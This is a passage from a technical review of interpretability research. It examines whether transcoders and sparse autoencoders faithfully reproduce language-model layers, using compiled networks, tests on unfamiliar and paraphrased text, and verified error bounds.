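If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features fired. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Setting the intermediate values e, f, g and h to zero between the layers would make the original network output 0 for every input, but would not change the transcoder's answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did read these values.

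Compiled transformers allow similar checks on attention and MLP layers together. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know what each part computes. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled two programs that detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". Only one of them computes separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current token is "b". The two programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

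Lžičař removed four intermediate results, each stored in two directions, and recorded how the outputs changed. He then tested whether other pairs of directions could explain the changes on sequences not used for fitting. The true pair had an error of practically zero, and pairs belonging to the wrong intermediate result had errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058. At the programs' final outputs, every random pair did as well as the true one. Even causal tests can fail to identify a mechanism, especially if they cover only the last step.

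These compiled networks were used to test candidate explanations, not trained surrogates of MLP layers. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) provide 86 small transformers that have known circuits and are more realistic. They left out SAEs because each model performs a single task and has too few features. They suggest building models that each perform many tasks. Such models would also be a good test for transcoders.

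## Fidelity on inputs unlike the training data

Lžičař's compiled programs accept only 30 sequences, so a researcher can test an explanation on every one, which is impossible with a language model. Researchers usually score a language model's surrogates on the same kind of text used to train them, and a high score there is weak evidence of fidelity on other text. Several simplified models have turned out to be less faithful on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence on transcoders is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar input can change what the original model computes as well as how closely the transcoder copies it.

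### Why a perfect fit can fail elsewhere

Suppose that an MLP layer has two inputs and one output,

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 3)

and that x₂ never exceeds 3 in the training text. The second neuron then never fires, and a surrogate that computes only ReLU(x₁) is exact on every training point.

| x₁ | x₂ | In the training text? | Layer | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
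| 2 | 3 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | no | 3 | 1 |

The surrogate also has an FVU of 0 on any held-out text of the same kind. More training would not help, because a feature for the second neuron could never reduce the error.

Whole networks can also fit the same training data but behave differently on new data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on small artificial tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly. A model's attention patterns on familiar data could be used to predict which rule it would follow on new data. A network's internals can therefore provide information about its behavior on unfamiliar inputs that its outputs on familiar inputs don't, which is a good reason to want surrogates that copy the mechanism. But when the researchers ablated the patterns, they found that some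 suppressed the rule they predicted, so an accurate prediction doesn't require a correct causal account.

*Position* (2026) argues that an explanation of a real mechanism should still hold when researchers change the data in a way that preserves the mechanism but breaks competing shortcuts. In the example above, this would mean raising x₂ above 3.

### Simplified attention in bracket and code models

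Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They simplified attention heads rather than MLP layers, but one of their methods closely resembles the dimension cut used for the Qwen formulas.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with vectors for earlier positions (the keys). The researchers kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

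With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The remaining dimensions seem to encode whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose some information about the exact depth. When the simplified head attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one.

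The researchers then trained four-layer models on Java code and simplified one head at a time. On average, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the text. When they reduced this head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training code, and only a small one for predicting spaces and keywords. The gap is apparently larger when a prediction depends on precise information that the simplification removed.

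A surrogate can also be unfaithful by being more accurate than the original model. Another simplification, which requires no data to fit, put all of a head's attention on its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new bracket patterns. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model was slightly more accurate, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

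Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow some of these gaps. Even then, the simplification might omit a feature that matters for new cases but accounts for little of the variance. The Qwen formulas may miss such features because their inputs and outputs are high-variance directions. They may also be less faithful on other kinds of text, since all of their training and test text came from Wikipedia.

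### Transcoders on new kinds of text

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested transcoders and SAEs for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the models' training data ended, financial filings, and prompts that tend to cause hallucinations. The transcoders changed the models' loss by 0.020 to 0.047, with the largest change on the hallucination prompts in both models. These changes are small, and the main comparison has no matching figure for ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the unfamiliar text.

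The researchers' explanation is that, on new text, the MLP layer's output varies in directions that the transcoder's decoder vectors cover less well. They first demonstrated this in a small network, where the error of a fixed SAE rose steadily as they gradually rotated and rescaled the inputs. For language models, they developed a repair that leaves the encoder unchanged, rotates the decoder towards the directions that are active in the new text, and then refits the decoder using about 2,000 activations. The table shows the effect on GPT-2's transcoder for the hallucination prompts. The causal score measures how far the predicted token's logit falls when the 32 most important features are removed.

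| Decoder | Distance from the active directions | Causal score | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.047 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The repair clearly works here, but the results in the table don't fit the explanation well. Fully closing the geometric gap made the causal score worse, and refitting alone produced most of the improvement in loss while closing less than a quarter of the gap. In Pythia-1.4B, the full repair reduced the change in loss only from 0.035 to 0.028. Refitting a decoder to each new kind of text also adapts the surrogate to the data, which is different from having copied the layer's function originally.

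Unfamiliar text can also make a surrogate less sparse. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small transformer on children's stories without typos, then trained SAEs on its residual stream. Putting a typo in every word increased the number of SAE features active over a story by nearly 30%. Features may also become less useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built on single SAE features performed worse than ordinary logistic regression under changes such as a switch of language.

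The training target seems to affect how well a replacement transfers. In *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) replaced blocks of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with linear maps. On text like the training data, maps trained to predict the next token had a loss 0.19 lower than maps trained to reproduce the blocks' output. On text unlike the training data, the maps trained on the blocks' output did better in all nine comparisons. These maps are much simpler than transcoders, but the result is a reason to be wary of surrogates trained on the network's final predictions, such as Zhang's transcoders for Othello.

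### Feature overlap under paraphrase

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested SAEs and transcoders from five model families on paraphrases, which are a milder change than a new language or type of document. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a target word in each, and changed the text before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, the next replaced every content word, and in the strongest, a language model rewrote the sentence.

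They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features at the target word before and after. If the two lists share ten features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows averages over each model's layers.

| Model | SAE, mild | SAE, medium | SAE, strong | Transcoder, mild | Transcoder, medium | Transcoder, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
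| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | – | – | – |

Feature overlap falls as paraphrases get stronger for both types of surrogate, and neither type is consistently more stable. The 73% and 95% reductions emphasised in the paper are for the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE. GPT-2's transcoders still kept about 18 of the 20 features under the mildest change.

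The overlaps are also lower than they would be for the paraphrases themselves. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's internal vector for each paraphrase and drew a box around these vectors, from the lowest to the highest value of each entry. They then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases gave the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which may not correspond to any text. In hundreds of dimensions, most points in the box probably don't correspond to any text.

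The most important caveat is that the model's own predicted next token changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If the model computes something different, a faithful surrogate should activate different features. This is more likely here because the target words have many senses, and a synonym earlier in the sentence can favour a different one. Conversely, Ladner and Althoff point out that a surrogate that activated the same features on every input would have perfect overlap but explain nothing.

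Changes in the top features can also coincide with better reconstruction. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features of GPT-2 SAEs stayed active under real paraphrases, without searching for bad cases. When they allowed 128 features to be active instead of 32, the share of the time that rare features stayed active fell from 65% to 50%, even though reconstruction error also fell. Many rare features are only just strong enough to be selected, so a slight change in the vector can cause another feature to be selected instead. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A list of the top 20 features has the same kind of cutoff.

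### Bounding the largest error

A better test compares the surrogate with the layer on the same changed input. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set of inputs H if, for every x in H and every output entry j,

|MLP(x)_j − TC(x)_j| ≤ δ

Unlike the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), δ depends on the largest difference, on any input x, between an entry of the layer's output MLP(x) and the same entry of the transcoder's output. If the layer outputs (1, 2, −1) and the transcoder outputs (1.2, 1.9, −1.5), the largest difference is 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5. If the model is fragile, both outputs can change a great deal without increasing δ, as long as they stay close to each other. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so its output is compared with x instead of MLP(x).

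H contains infinitely many points, so a program called a verifier works with the whole box at once. It first calculates the lowest and highest input that each neuron or feature can receive. It then encloses each nonlinear function between two parallel lines over that range. Suppose that the layer computes ReLU(x), the transcoder computes 0.9·ReLU(x), and x lies between −1 and 1. Then

ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5

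0.9·ReLU(x) lies between 0.45x and 0.45x + 0.45

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the difference lies between 0.05x − 0.45 and 0.05x + 0.5, so its absolute value is at most 0.55 over the whole range. This proves δ-equivalence for δ = 0.55, but the largest absolute difference is actually 0.1, at x = 1. The bound is loose because the unit could be on or off within this range. If the range were instead 1 to 2, both functions would be straight lines and the verifier would find the exact maximum, 0.2.

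Ladner and Althoff therefore report both an upper bound on the largest error, from the verifier, and a lower bound, from a search for points where the error is large. Only the lower bound can prove that a surrogate is inaccurate, since a high upper bound may just mean that the verifier overestimated the error. For an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds for the SAE were 0.06 and 0.23 under the mildest paraphrases, and 0.19 and 1.9 under the strongest.

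In GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers for SAEs and transcoders, and are generally higher for transcoders. Because the lower bound rises too, the trend can't come from the verifier alone. However, δ is in the raw units of the activations, so part of the rise could reflect larger vectors. It could also reflect wider boxes in later layers. Dividing δ by the typical size of the layer's output would help separate these causes.

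A larger δ in later layers also doesn't necessarily harm the model's predictions more. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derived a statistical bound on a model's average loss from its performance with an SAE inserted. Later layers had tighter bounds in Llama-3-8B, partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the SAE's errors, but depth made much less difference in GPT-2 small. The bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, so it gives no guarantee for text unlike that data.

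δ-equivalence does cover unfamiliar inputs, provided that they fall inside the box, but it constrains only the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests looking for a theoretical limit on how far the internal computations of a model and its surrogate can differ when reconstruction is good. The bounds also apply to one layer at a time. To extend them to a whole model, the possible outputs of each block would have to fit inside the next block's box, and the present boxes are too small for that.

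### Training for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2. At each training step, they calculated the range of errors over a whole box and penalised the size of that range as well as the ordinary reconstruction error. This cut the upper bound on the error by roughly 90%. A search for points with large errors also found smaller errors than before, so retraining reduced the SAE's actual errors as well as making it easier to verify.

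The improvement is less impressive in absolute terms. The median upper bound was still about 50, although every entry in a typical paraphrase box stays within 0.7 of its middle value. Another test used boxes with the same radius for every entry. The table shows the median upper bound.

| Radius of the box | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
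| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, retraining almost tripled the bound. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and also report slightly worse reconstruction of the original sentences.

The retrained SAE averaged 14 active features per input, down from 74 before retraining. The paper presents this as a gain in interpretability, but it could also mean that the SAE represents less of the input. If a surrogate gave the same output everywhere in a typical box, its error would vary by at most 0.7 either way, so a surrogate can get a tighter bound by responding less to the input. Measuring KL divergence with the retrained SAE in place would show whether it still preserves the information the model uses.

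Retraining did little to stabilize the top features. Only two or three of the 20 are guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout a box. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others could ever exceed its lowest possible value. The test is strict because it lets every competing feature reach its maximum, even if no single input would raise them all at once. The other 17 or 18 features may therefore be more stable than the guarantee suggests. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the model's fragility. That is plausible given the 21% of changed predictions, but the strictness of the test and the size of the boxes could also explain it.
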